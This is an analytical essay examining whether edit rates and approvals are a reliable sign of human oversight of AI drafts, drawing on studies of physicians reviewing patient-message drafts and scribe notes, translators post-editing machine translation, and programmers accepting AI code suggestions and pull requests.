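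Only one of the 20 physicians corrected all four errors. Each error was missed by at least 13 physicians, and the ketoacidosis error was missed by 15. Yet most physicians did edit the drafts. Only 7 to 9 of them (35% to 45%) sent each flawed draft unchanged, so 6 to 8 edited the ketoacidosis draft and still left the error in.

The counts for the other three drafts are less certain. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* gives an average miss rate of 66.6%, which leaves room for only about 13 misses on each, so roughly 4 to 6 physicians edited each of those drafts without fixing the error. Twenty physicians reviewing four flawed drafts makes 80 reviews, which divide up approximately like this:

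| What the physician did with a flawed draft | Reviews out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Sent it unedited | 28 to 36 |
| Edited it but left the error | 18 to 26 |
| Edited it and corrected the error | 26 |

When physicians edited a flawed draft, they fixed the error only 50% to 59% of the time, so an edit did not reliably show that the error was gone.

The catch rate can be no higher than the edited share divided by the error rate. All four of these drafts contained errors, so the limit here equals the edited share, 55% to 65%. The actual catch rate was about a third, well below that limit.

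This was a small simulation with no patients at risk, and the physicians may have been less careful than they are at work, or more careful because researchers were watching. All of them worked from drafts, so we can't tell how many would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing their own replies. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. That is plausible, but every physician saw the same mix of good and bad drafts, so the experiment couldn't test it. Of the physicians, 90% said they trusted the tool's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

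### Advice that is "not completely wrong"

A physician can also notice a problem and decide to leave it. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine eye surgeons in India answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery. Each question got three answers from surgeons, one written from scratch, one made by editing a GPT-4o draft, and one made by typing instructions for the model to revise its draft. The surgeons changed only 34 of the 144 drafts (24%) when they could edit directly and 51 (35%) when they could type instructions.

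The clinicians probably read the drafts they left unedited. In the direct-editing condition, they averaged 27.9 seconds per answer overall and 50.2 seconds on the answers they edited, which works out to about 21 seconds for each unedited one. The drafts were around 60 words long, so that was enough time to read one but not to look much up.

One surgeon said he edited only where he strongly disagreed. He would have told patients to wait two weeks before taking a "head bath", but he left a draft that said one week because it was "not completely wrong". Sharma and colleagues treat this as automation bias. It could also be reasonable judgement, since he compared the advice with his own practice and decided that the difference didn't matter. The edit log would look the same if he had never noticed the number. Another surgeon was more worried and said that such answers "can manipulate our thinking".

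The surgeons did correct some plain mistakes. One surgeon changed a draft's claim to patients that no needle goes into the eye during cataract surgery, writing instead that some steps do use needles. Another flagged advice to fast for six hours before surgery, when two hours is enough under local anaesthesia.

Other surgeons from the group then rated all 432 answers without knowing how their colleagues had produced them. They rated the edited drafts more accurate, more complete and less harmful than the answers written from scratch. They judged 14 of the answers from scratch harmful, compared with 7 of the directly edited drafts and 5 of those revised by instruction. If the hospital had taken the 24% edited share as a sign of poor oversight and had doctors write every answer themselves again, its patients would apparently have got worse answers. But nobody had counted the errors in the original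 drafts, so these ratings don't show what share of them the surgeons caught.

The drafts also influenced what the surgeons sent. Their answers averaged 90 characters when written from scratch and 335 when they edited a draft directly. An earlier experiment with cancer specialists at Mass General Brigham, published in 2024, also suggests that AI drafts influence replies. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experiment's six physicians answered 100 invented patient messages. Their AI-assisted replies, like the AI's own, were longer than their unaided ones, and different physicians' replies became more alike. The experiment's researchers judged 58% of GPT-4's drafts acceptable without editing and 7% unsafe if left unedited.

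A physician who stays close to the draft and edits it sentence by sentence may never ask what is missing. That is harmless if the draft covers everything that matters, but the AI replies in that experiment gave less direct instruction about what to do than the physicians' own replies, though they offered more education.

An invented fact may be easier to catch, since it conflicts with the record. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 draft discharge notes that found only one fabrication, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six physicians removed it, and the one who didn't was the least experienced. The audit also found six omissions, but when the same physicians wrote those notes by hand, they left out the same item in 21 of 36 cases, so those details may not have mattered much. Counting every omission as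 a consequential error produces a high error rate and a low catch rate, whatever the reviewers do.

### Used and ignored drafts in real inboxes

In a working clinic, clinicians can ignore drafts they dislike. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to check for errors in 1,570 drafts that Stanford's clinicians received between October 2024 and January 2025. The model was shown how clinicians had answered similar messages in the past. It flagged 36 errors in the 132 drafts that clinicians had used (0.27 per draft) and 989 in the 1,438 they had discarded (0.69 per draft).

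The clinicians tended to pick the better drafts, which is some evidence that they scrutinized drafts before editing them. That doesn't mean they discarded the others because of errors, since they passed over most drafts, good and bad. The model flagged only 307 of the 1,570 drafts, so at least 1,131 of the discarded ones, or 79%, had no flagged error.

Chen and colleagues expected obvious flaws to discourage clinicians from using a draft, and subtle ones to go unnoticed. Their results fit that expectation. The drafts clinicians used were less likely than unused drafts to have the wrong patient's name or data, and slightly more likely to fail to send the patient for urgent care or to omit advice about when to seek help. I would not rely on the difference in those last two errors.

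The increases were between 0.3 and 1.1 percentage points, and a single error among 132 drafts changes a rate by 0.8 points. The model's error labels were also unreliable, exactly matching a physician's on only half of the 100 drafts the physician checked. The errors were in the drafts, so clinicians may have corrected some of the 36 before sending.

In an older trial in San Diego, clinicians made the kind of changes that oversight is meant to produce. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* reproduces a draft that offered a patient a new prescription for a 1.75 mg dose. The physician kept the draft's pleasantries but replaced the offer with a warning that the dose was fairly high and a question about side effects. Another draft suggested an X-ray for elbow pain, and the physician explained that an X-ray was unlikely to show much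 without an injury.

The San Diego researchers gave AI drafts to 52 volunteers, about half of whom started three weeks after the rest, and compared them with 70 colleagues who received no drafts. Access to drafts increased reading time by 21.8% and reply length by 17.9%, with no significant change in writing time. The software also added a line telling patients that the physician had "reviewed and edited" the message. That line appears at the bottom of one of the published AI drafts, which no physician had yet worked on.

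At the Dutch hospital, physicians who kept a meaningful part of the draft spent a median of 53 seconds reading and 74 writing, compared with 34 and 88 for those who started from a blank page. Total time was about the same, at 153 and 157 seconds. The extra 19 seconds of reading is roughly the time it takes to read a 50-word draft once. But physicians who deleted nearly all of the draft also read for 54 seconds, so reading time didn't distinguish those who kept the text from those who rejected it.

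Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues conclude that the pattern of use "implicates safe use", but their data don't support this because they did not measure errors in the drafts or the replies. To comply with European rules on medical devices, the hospital had instructed the model not to give medical advice, so physicians had to add it themselves. This would produce heavy editing even if every draft was correct. Use of the drafts also varied by specialty, with neurologists starting from the draft for 95% of their replies and gastroenterologists for 30%, although the model had the same instructions in both departments.

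The results of Stanford's first pilot, in 2023, also don't show how well clinicians checked the drafts. According to Hu and colleagues' summary, clinicians saved no time but reported less workload and exhaustion, which is a good reason to offer drafts.

Across the live pilots, Guo and colleagues report a near-universal need for edits before sending, which makes the bound on the catch rate uninformative.

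### How much would a doctor edit a colleague's reply?

Some of this editing would happen even if a competent doctor had written the draft. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, estimated how much. They compared drafts with replies that clinicians had written independently, using a language model to match the content of the two. Precision is the share of the draft that also appears in the clinician's reply, so the clinician wouldn't have to delete it. Recall is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains, so the clinician wouldn't have to add it. The score combines them:

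edit-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If additions and deletions take the same effort, the score estimates the share of the work that a draft would save. The best AI model scored 0.26, or about 26%. Three experts also answered the same 40 messages, and when Seegmiller and colleagues treated one expert's reply as a draft for another, the score was 0.24. Even with a draft written by another expert, an expert would still have to do about three quarters of the work to produce their own reply.

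Some of the disagreement was about what a reply should include. Clinicians differed widely on contingency plans, such as whom to call if a symptom gets worse, and some thought these plans burdened patients more than they helped.

The estimate almost certainly exaggerates how much clinicians would edit, because the experts wrote their replies without seeing a draft, and people accept plenty of wording they would never have written. The Indian surgeons left 76% of their drafts untouched, although their own answers were about a quarter as long as the drafts. Still, the comparison makes it hard to read a high edit rate as a sign that reviewers are finding errors.

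Seegmiller and colleagues used nearly all of their 146,000 portal conversations for training, and their evaluation sets held 300, 100 and 300 messages. They write that their hospital network was not an early adopter of AI-drafted replies, so they couldn't try their models on live messages. They have yet to measure how long real editing takes. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the wrong impression by presenting this work as a study of 146,000 conversations on a portal that uses AI to draft replies.

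One of Dartmouth's examples shows what a valuable edit would look like. A 32-year-old woman taking an acid reflux drug wrote about constant nausea. The AI suggested she might need to adjust her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. Only 2% of drafts from models without special training or prompting included questions about symptoms, compared with 36% of clinicians' replies.

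Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guesses that drafts will bring a substantial benefit only once physicians edit less than 30% of the content. A hospital that buys the software to reduce workload therefore wants edit rates to fall. If it also treats a high edit rate as proof of oversight, it will have to interpret the same fall as a sign of weaker oversight.

Reviewers often find reasons to edit human drafts too. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), physicians supervised simulated consultations and reviewed the resulting messages to patients. They saw no clinically significant reason to edit 55% of the messages written by an AI, 58% of those written by other physicians, and 45% of those written by nurse practitioners or physician assistants. An edit rate for AI drafts would be easier to interpret alongside the same reviewers' edit rate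 for human drafts.

Better drafts should also need less editing from equally careful people. Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, had six clinicians rate replies to 51 patient messages without telling them which system had written each one. Drafts from Epic, the medical records company, averaged 2.95 out of 5 for quality, while drafts from two hospital-managed systems averaged 4.27 and 4.39. Editing effort, which was expected rather than measured from logged edits, was 2.38 on a four-point scale for Epic's drafts and 1.46 and 1.41 for the others.

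### Can edit trends reveal a loss of vigilance?

The Davis scribe pilot has data on both edits and errors, but the two are not linked. Physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words in the 960 notes with usable figures, and left 143 of those notes (14.9%) unedited. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of words changed.

Physicians rated 356 draft notes from their own clinics. They reported omissions in 18%, invented content in 11.5% and accidental inclusions, such as a detail attributed to the wrong person, in 9.3%. They scored each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. Nineteen notes, or 5.3%, had an error that scored 4 or 5. These errors included a wrong dose in the treatment plan and an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain that the physician had never given.

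Ear, nose and throat specialists gave a perfect score to all 26 drafts they rated, yet they changed a median of 34.4% of the words in their notes, compared with 8.3% in family practice and 9.5% in internal medicine. There were only three of these specialists, with edit figures for 21 of their notes, and the rated notes may not be the ones with edit figures. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* describes clinicians rewriting drafts to fit the norms of their specialty, which could explain heavy editing despite perfect scores. The specialists may also have rated the drafts generously or hastily. The survey asked whether a draft left out anything they would have included, and answering "no" every time seems a little inconsistent with changing a third of the words.

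Taylor and colleagues propose tracking trends in heavily edited and unedited notes, which they expect to give early warning of changes in physicians' vigilance. The current figures, however, reveal little about how many serious errors physicians catch. Physicians edited 85.1% of notes, and 5.3% of notes contained a serious error. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an upper bound of about 1,600% on the catch rate, which can't exceed 100% anyway. The bound would limit the catch rate for serious errors only if the edited share fell below 5.3%, with physicians leaving about 95% of notes unedited.

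Counting milder errors doesn't help much. About 32% of the rated notes had some quality concern, so the bound would be informative only if the unedited share rose from 15% to more than 68%. Physicians could report only the errors they noticed, so the true error rates could be higher, but they would have to exceed 85% to change the conclusion.

A rise in the share of unedited notes could still be a warning sign, even if it proved nothing, but it might be too small to detect. Suppose that Davis physicians catch every serious error today, and that their other edits are independent of those corrections. If they stopped catching serious errors but kept making their other edits, the unedited share would rise from 14.9% to 15.7%, or eight more notes out of 960. Chance alone could move the share by more than two percentage points in either direction.

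The proposal is better at detecting a physician who stops reading the drafts. Someone who signs every note without reading it makes no edits, so their share of unedited notes would climb towards 100%, and a hospital would be right to investigate. The hospital would need each physician's share, because one such physician may not be noticeable in an average over 31. The average percentage of words changed is a poor substitute because it mixes untouched notes with rewritten ones.

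Taylor and colleagues are also studying how the vendor's edit figure correlates with physicians' error ratings. If they can match the two note by note, they could find out whether drafts with errors get more edits than drafts without them. They would still need to read the final notes to know whether the edits fixed the errors.

### The same clinicians over time

There is little evidence on how review changes with experience. *From authoring to editing*, published in October 2026, argues that research on AI scribes has focused on time and burden and has not measured whether clinicians catch errors in the notes.

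The San Diego trial followed its first group for about six weeks after they got the drafts. Their median reading time rose from 26 to 31 seconds in the first three weeks and stayed at 31 in the next three. Judging by reading time, they didn't start skimming in that period, but six weeks may be too short for complacency to develop.

In another, longer pilot, Hu and colleagues report that use of the drafts rose from 17.5% in the first phase to 35.8% at a later follow-up. By then 17 nurses had joined the 27 physicians, and nurses may get more messages that suit a draft, so the rise doesn't show that the original physicians came to trust the AI more. Clinicians used 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing.

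Health professionals surveyed in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* reported checking about 70% of AI-drafted content on average. Those who trusted the tools more checked less, and those who had found errors checked more. If the same holds for individuals over time, a run of good drafts would make clinicians less careful until they found an error. But the survey compared different people at one point in time, and some of those who check less may be concentrating on the passages where they expect mistakes.

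British family doctors report editing habits that vary just as much. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed 141 who use AI scribes. Forty-four per cent said they find errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation, and 41% said they correct nearly all of it. Another 16% said they correct 10% or less. The bound may be informative for a doctor in that last group. If 30% of the notes contain errors and the doctor edits only 10%, at least two thirds of the faulty notes go into the record uncorrected. That need not be negligence, because about half of the users considered the errors insignificant or minor. Somebody would have to check the unedited notes to know whether the errors left in them were harmless.

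## Do translators' edits track the errors in machine translation?

Some organisations were already using corrected machine translations in the 1980s. Translators call this correction work post-editing, and it has had an international standard since 2017. Much of the research has focused on how much work the corrections take, because machine translation is not worth adopting unless it saves money or effort, as Lesznyák (2026) points out in *The productivity of post-editing*. An organisation that wants evidence of oversight also needs to know how many errors remained after post-editing, but only some studies counted them.

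### Three kinds of effort

The German translation researcher Hans Krings divided post-editing effort into three kinds. Technical effort is deleting, typing and moving text, temporal effort is the time spent, and cognitive effort is the thinking. Krings's book on the subject, *Repairing Texts*, appeared in English in 2001 and, according to Jakobsen's *Book review*, began as a German postdoctoral thesis in 1994.

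An edit rate measures only the technical effort that survives in the final text. A translator may compare a long sentence with the original, look up a term and conclude that the machine was right, which takes time and thought but produces no edit. Technical effort, time and thought are all part of workload, but scrutiny depends mostly on thought, so it matters how closely keystrokes track it.

Researchers can't record thought directly, so they use pauses and eye movements as indirect measures. *Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction* (2021) counts any gap of more than a second between keystrokes as a pause. By that measure, people paused more often on longer sentences and less often when post-editing than when translating from scratch. Eye-tracking studies record how often and how long people's eyes rest on the text, on the assumption that people look longer at harder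 passages.

These measures tend to rise and fall together. *Post-editing neural machine translation versus phrase-based machine translation for English–Chinese* (Jia, Carl and Wang, 2019) studied 68 student translators and found that all its measures of effort were positively correlated. *Estimating post-editing effort* (2019) describes an experiment in which people looked longer at machine translations that differed more from a reference translation.

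But a positive correlation can be weak. *Translator2Vec* (2019) cites research from 2012 that found HTER, the edit rate translators use, to be a limited guide to cognitive effort and recommended editing time instead. Maarit Koponen's 2012 work, as summarised in Yamada's *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators* (2019), suggests a reason. The sentences that took people little effort mostly needed a different word ending or a simple word swap, while the hard ones more often needed a new word order or the repair of a mistranslated idiom. Swapping a word and repairing an idiom can change the same amount of text, so two sentences with equal edit rates may have needed very different amounts of thought.

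### Thirteen planted errors

Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, measured both editing and errors. They recruited 42 professional translators, half working from English into Italian and half into Dutch. An open-source translation model produced the drafts from abstracts of medical papers and social media posts. Twenty-four translators did the main editing, six had edited the same texts beforehand, and twelve judged the results.

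The experiment tested whether highlighting likely errors helps. Each language had four groups of three translators. The first group saw plain text. The second saw highlights on passages that at least two of the three earlier translators had changed. The third saw highlights from XCOMET, a model trained on human error annotations, and the fourth saw highlights wherever the translation model had been uncertain. Each group had one fast, one average and one slow translator, judging by their speed on a practice task.

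The researchers also planted 13 critical errors in the drafts. One removed the "No" from "No significant differences were found", and another replaced one enzyme's name with another's. Others swapped numbers, reversed the meaning of a verb or corrupted an acronym.

Translators who saw plain text changed 5% of the characters in Italian and 14% in Dutch. Those who saw highlights changed 12% to 16% in Italian and 9% to 11% in Dutch. The highlights seem to have more than doubled editing in Italian and reduced it in Dutch, and Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural factors may partly explain the difference.

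A single translator could account for the Dutch drop. The three Dutch translators who worked with plain text changed 2%, 10% and 19% of the medical abstracts, and 7%, 18% and 32% of the social media posts. Without the heaviest editor, the average is about 9%, no higher than the average with highlights. In the team's regression, editing rose significantly for Italian but did not drop significantly for Dutch, and whether a passage stayed unedited depended strongly on who was editing it.

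The six translators with plain text each had 13 planted errors to catch, and together they caught 34 out of a possible 78 (44%). Translators with highlights caught 60% to 63%, depending on the method.

More than half of the extra catches involved four corrupted acronyms. Translators with plain text caught these once in 24 chances, while those with highlights caught them 7 to 11 times. For the other nine errors, the catch rate was 61% with plain text and 70% to 74% with highlights. Highlights did not help with the missing "no", which three of the six translators with plain text caught, compared with seven of the 18 with highlights. The uncertainty method highlighted every planted error in both languages, but the translators who used it still left 40% of them in the text.

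Most translators said afterwards that the highlights hadn't influenced their editing or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. One called the highlights "more of an eye distraction". Perhaps the translators underestimated the help they got, or perhaps the groups with highlights happened to include more careful people, which is quite possible with six translators in each.

### Did the Dutch translators edit less and catch more?

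If the Dutch translators with highlights edited less but caught more planted errors, less editing would have accompanied closer scrutiny. However, Sarti and colleagues report catches only for the two languages combined. From those figures, the Dutch catch rate could be anywhere from 21% to 67% with plain text and from 33% to 89% with highlights. These ranges overlap too much to show whether it rose.

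One set of highlights marked passages that at least two of three translators had changed when they edited the texts beforehand. These highlights covered 11 of the 13 planted errors in Dutch but only five in Italian. (One entry may be wrong, since the list doesn't quite add up to the reported total.) In the main experiment, the Dutch translators also edited more than the Italians when both had plain text. The Dutch texts may therefore have had more scrutiny as well as more editing, although the error counts and the editing rates come from different translators.

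The question is easier to answer from the errors left after editing, because Sarti and colleagues report them for each language. Professional annotators marked the errors in a random sample of 148 passages, before and after editing. The table shows the average number of errors left per translator, with major errors first and all errors in brackets.

| What the translators saw | Italian text edited | Italian errors left | Dutch text edited | Dutch errors left |
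|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Draft before editing) | – | 55 (150) | – | 39 (134) |
| Plain text | 5% | 19 (98) | 14% | 24 (101) |
| Highlights from earlier translators' edits | 12% | 6 (44) | 10% | 32 (120) |
| Highlights from XCOMET | 16% | 28 (99) | 9% | 30 (134) |
| Highlights from the model's uncertainty | 13% | 42 (119) | 11% | 18 (84) |

In Italian, the amount edited was a poor guide to how many major errors remained. The translators with plain text changed 5% of the characters and left 19 major errors. Those with uncertainty highlights changed 13% and left 42, while those with highlights from earlier translators changed 12% and left six. Ranking the groups by edit rate would put the plain-text translators last, although they left fewer major errors than two of the groups with highlights.

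The Dutch figures better support the edit rate as a measure of oversight quality, since the two groups that edited least left the most errors. The only exception was the group with uncertainty highlights, which edited less than the plain-text group but also left fewer errors.

The Dutch translators who saw highlighting edited less than the plain-text group mainly outside the highlighted passages, where they changed 6% to 8% of the text, compared with 11% or 12%. In the highlighted passages, the rates were similar, at 20% to 26% compared with 22% to 28%. The translators may have taken a lack of highlighting as a sign that the text was safe, which would be a form of automation bias. But the one heavy editor in the plain-text group could also explain much of the gap.

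Each row depends on only three translators per language, and the annotators didn't always agree about what counted as an error. For example, one annotator gave 100 out of 100 to the machine's Dutch translation of an English sentence about growth that outpaces "quality assurance and education". A translator who saw the Dutch word for education highlighted replaced it with another Dutch word for education and changed nothing else. A different annotator gave the edited sentence only 80, marked a word the translator hadn't changed as a mistranslation, and proposed a version with the machine's original word for education.

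A translator's speed was no better than the edit rate as a sign of careless work. Fast translators changed an average of 3% or 4% of the medical abstracts, while the average-speed and slow groups changed 9% to 12%. Yet Sarti and colleagues found no clear relationship between a translator's speed and how much the quality improved. They compared median improvements, which would hardly change if a fast translator missed one serious error in fifty passages. Still, many of the slower translators' extra edits apparently made little difference to quality.

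### Does fluent output hide errors?

Machine translation used to make obvious mistakes, such as untranslated words and scrambled grammar. The neural systems that replaced statistical ones around 2016 produce smoother sentences, which may make mistranslations harder to notice.

Yamada tested this by repeating an experiment from 2014, in which 43 Japanese students corrected Google's statistical translation of a 486-word English text about Steve Jobs. In 2017, 28 students with similar English skills corrected Google's neural translation of the same text.

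| | Statistical system | Neural system |
|---|---|---|
| Major errors in the draft | 31 | 10 |
| Amount of editing | 24.7% | 21.0% |
| Major errors left, per student | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| Catch rate for major errors | 78% | 68% |

Major errors fell by two thirds, but editing fell by only 15%. Students evidently changed a lot of text for other reasons, including minor errors. The neural draft had a few more of these. Yamada had earlier found that students changed 22.9% of their own first drafts when revising them, slightly more than they changed in the neural draft.

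The lower catch rate fits the idea that fluent text hides errors. Yamada attributes it to the neural system making mistakes much like the students' own, which made them hard for the students to spot. But the evidence is fairly weak. In the conclusion, Yamada describes the difference in correction rates as not significant. The draft also had only ten major errors, so a single error that every student missed would lower the catch rate by ten percentage points.

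The students may also have been as careful as before, if the neural system mainly removed the errors that were easy to catch. It did fix the problems in two sentences where students had missed many errors in 2014, but two other sentences caused the most trouble with both systems.

Those two troublesome sentences show that the amount of editing can reveal little about a particular error. The first concerned Gil Amelio, then head of Apple, who "turned to" the company NeXT. The neural system wrote that he had moved to NeXT. The translation read naturally, and most students overlooked the error. They edited this sentence less than average, at 15%, but it accounted for 38% of all the errors they left in the text.

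In the other sentence, Jobs "was credited" as an executive producer of *Toy Story*, which the system translated as having become a member. Students' edit rate on this sentence was above average, at 24.5%, but the sentence accounted for 14% of the remaining errors. Some realised that "became a member" made no sense and wrote instead that Jobs had invested money. An edit log would show a change in the right place, but the translation was still wrong. These students had paid attention but didn't know enough English to correct it.

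Research with professionals gives some support to the worry about fluency. Yamada reports that a 2017 study by Comparin and Mendes found that post-editors correctly revised 85% of the errors in machine translations from English into Italian. Fluency errors fell, but a relatively large number of accuracy errors remained. This suggests that people correct fluency errors more reliably than accuracy errors, whether or not newer systems have made the problem worse.

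A more recent comparison weakly supports the same conclusion. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, had people correct three commercial systems' French translations of research abstracts, without telling them which system had produced each draft. DeepL's drafts had the best quality scores and got the fewest edits. But after editing, the texts that began as DeepL drafts averaged 84.5 out of 100, while those that began as Systran's weaker drafts averaged 89.7. Editors may have trusted the better drafts too much. A few bad texts could also explain the difference, because the scores come from only 24 abstracts and a single critical error in a 150-word abstract lowers its score by about 17 points.

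### Translators and subject experts

Minder and colleagues also compared the edits of 16 researchers in language technology, the subject of the abstracts, with those of four translators and linguists, including students. The team encouraged the researchers to edit translations of their own papers. Across all 337 edited abstracts, the researchers' edit rates were about twice the translators' for every system. For DeepL, they were 13.8% and 7.1%.

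In this case, the researchers edited more heavily and also caught more errors. In the 24 abstracts that both groups edited, the researchers correctly fixed 255 of 353 errors (72%), and the translators fixed 194 of 358 (54%). The researchers left 68 errors untouched, while the translators left 131. The texts scored 61.7 before editing, 87.2 after the researchers edited them, and 77.9 after the translators did.

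So an edit rate would have ranked the groups correctly but exaggerated the gap between them. The researchers' edit rate was about double the translators', but their catch rate was only a third higher. The researchers also made twice as many acceptable changes to text that was already correct, and introduced 33 new errors to the translators' 26.

Minder and colleagues offer two explanations for the translators' lighter editing. Translators learn to make only the changes a text needs, and these translators may have lacked the specialised knowledge to recognise errors. An edit rate can't distinguish between the two. The 131 untouched errors suggest that restraint doesn't fully explain the lighter editing, since a restrained editor would still fix a wrong technical term they recognised. Many of the researchers were editing their own work, so they had the unusual advantage of knowing what each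 sentence was supposed to mean.

A physician checking the note of a visit they conducted an hour ago is in a similar position to those researchers. A nurse answering a message from a patient she has never met is closer to the translators, because she may read the draft carefully and still not know that a detail is wrong. Her edit rate could be lower than the physician's even if both took equal care.

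### What translators have that other reviewers lack

A translator can compare the draft with the source text sentence by sentence and find omissions, additions and changed numbers, because the source contains everything the translation should say. Krings had some people post-edit without the source, to test whether companies could save money by hiring staff who knew only one language. Later experiments found that people who edit this way produce worse translations.

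Most reviewers of AI drafts have no equivalent of the translator's source text. A patient's message and medical record contain facts that a reply must agree with, but not the right advice, so a physician has to work that out independently to notice that a draft fails to recommend urgent care. A clinical note does have a source, but unless the conversation with the patient was recorded, the physician has to check the note from memory. Experience from translation is therefore most useful for errors that a reviewer can check against a document, such as a wrong dose or date, and less useful for errors of judgement.

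This also makes it risky to apply translators' catch rates to other work. Professionals who had the source text caught 44% of the planted errors without highlights, and people with less to compare against might catch even fewer. But a doctor may notice an absurd dose immediately, while a translator without medical training could miss a corrupted medical acronym even with the source text.

The methods are easier to transfer. *Time Is Effort* (2025) applies the concept of post-editing effort to grammar-correction tools and mentions similar work on text summaries. In both cases the editor can consult an original text, as a translator can. Patient-messaging software could also log pauses between keystrokes, alongside the reading and writing times that some hospitals have already measured.

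The finding most likely to apply elsewhere is that edit rates vary widely between people. The three Dutch translators with plain text all worked on the same medical abstracts, yet one changed nine times as much as another. Physicians' edit rates in the Davis pilot also varied widely, but each physician had different patients and drafts, so some of that variation may reflect draft quality.

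## What do accepted code suggestions and uncommented approvals show?

Programmers can check a draft by running it, which translators and doctors can't do. If a programmer tests a suggested function on a dozen awkward inputs, finds that it works and leaves it unchanged, she has checked it well, but an edit log would contain no record of her testing. Software companies also keep records such as clicks on "accept" and approvals of proposed changes, which are as easy to count as edits and about as hard to interpret.

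### Accepting first and checking later

GitHub Copilot, one of the first widely used AI coding assistants, suggests code in grey as the programmer types, and a keystroke inserts it. In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) matched survey answers from 2,047 Copilot users to logs of what they did with its suggestions. The researchers, all at GitHub, wanted to know which figure in the logs best reflected how productive people felt.

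Users accepted 27% of the suggestions they saw. The team also checked whether each accepted suggestion was still in the code after 30 seconds and after two, five and ten minutes, either unchanged or less than 33% edited. They reasoned that programmers waste time reading a wrong suggestion and then going back to delete it. But the acceptance rate correlated with perceived productivity more strongly than any measure of how much code remained.

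Acceptance of code suggestions correlated only weakly with productivity scores (0.24), accounting for about 6% of their variation. The finding also has little bearing on oversight, because a programmer who accepts everything unread may feel very productive.

Programmers don't always review a suggestion before accepting it. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Reading Between the Lines*, had 21 programmers watch recordings of their own Copilot sessions and label their activity in each of 3,137 short segments. The label "Deferring Thought For Later" meant accepting a suggestion without fully verifying it and planning to verify it afterwards. This can be sensible, because accepted code appears in the editor's colours, which are easier to read than the grey of a suggestion. When suggestions arrive one line at a time, a programmer may also accept several and judge them together. Using the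 labels nearly doubled the team's estimate of the time programmers spent dealing with suggestions.

A click on "accept" therefore shows only that the programmer wanted the text in the file, possibly just to read it. Later edits and deletions show other things. Take an invented programmer who accepts ten suggestions:

- She deletes two within seconds, because she only wanted to see them in colour.
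- She renames variables in three, to match the rest of the program.
- She corrects one that would have skipped the last customer in a list.
- She leaves four untouched, having tested three and forgotten about the fourth.

Her log contains ten acceptances, four edits and two deletions. Only one edit corrected a consequential error, and the log records the suggestion she forgot the same way as the three she tested. That suggestion would count as a success even under Ansible Lightspeed's strong acceptance rate.

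If a developer finds a fault in an accepted suggestion the next morning, Copilot's ten-minute window for tracking edits has already closed. A longer window wouldn't necessarily help because, as Ziegler and colleagues point out, an accepted suggestion eventually becomes ordinary code, which people change for reasons unrelated to its original quality.

### A company that doubled its output

AI agents can now write a whole change across many files and submit it as a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the change into the main program. A colleague normally reviews the proposal first and can comment on particular lines, ask for revisions or simply approve it. Approval without any written comment is the closest equivalent in code review to sending a draft unedited.

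*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The study used the company's records of 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, with a panel of 802 developers. By the end of that period, about 90% of new changes carried the company's label for AI-written work, and the average developer produced about twice as many changes as before the order.

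The company's total output of changes grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of changes with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share approved without a comment stayed near 50%.

That steady 50% is a little misleading because it is a share of a much larger total. The table converts the shares into approximate numbers of changes for every 100 changes in early 2025, assuming the starting shares apply to those months.

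| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval | 50 | 145 |
| No human review | 11 | 100 |
| All changes | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers as a group commented on more changes than before, but there were also one and a half times as many reviewers. On average, each commented on roughly the same number of changes as before and approved about twice as many without comment. The same was true of the median reviewer, who left comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled.

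### Less scrutiny, or less that needed it?

Reviewers may have run out of time and started approving changes they hadn't read properly. But a reviewer can also approve a change without comment after reading it carefully and finding nothing wrong. If the AI wrote better code than people had, or if most of the extra changes were trivial, reviewers would have had less to comment on.

The extra changes don't look trivial. The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share of changes with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. New features and bug fixes increased faster than changes overall, while routine maintenance grew at about the overall rate. Most of the growth came in newer parts of the company's code, where a mistake may matter less than in its old core product. But He and colleagues have no data on how serious a mistake in each change would have been.

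Review times look more consistent with an overloaded queue than with a shortage of things to discuss, because reviewers with less to say should also have finished sooner. Before the surge, one in ten of the changes that received a written comment took longer than about 63 hours from first commit to merging or closing. That threshold rose to 114 hours at the peak and was still around 73 in 2026.

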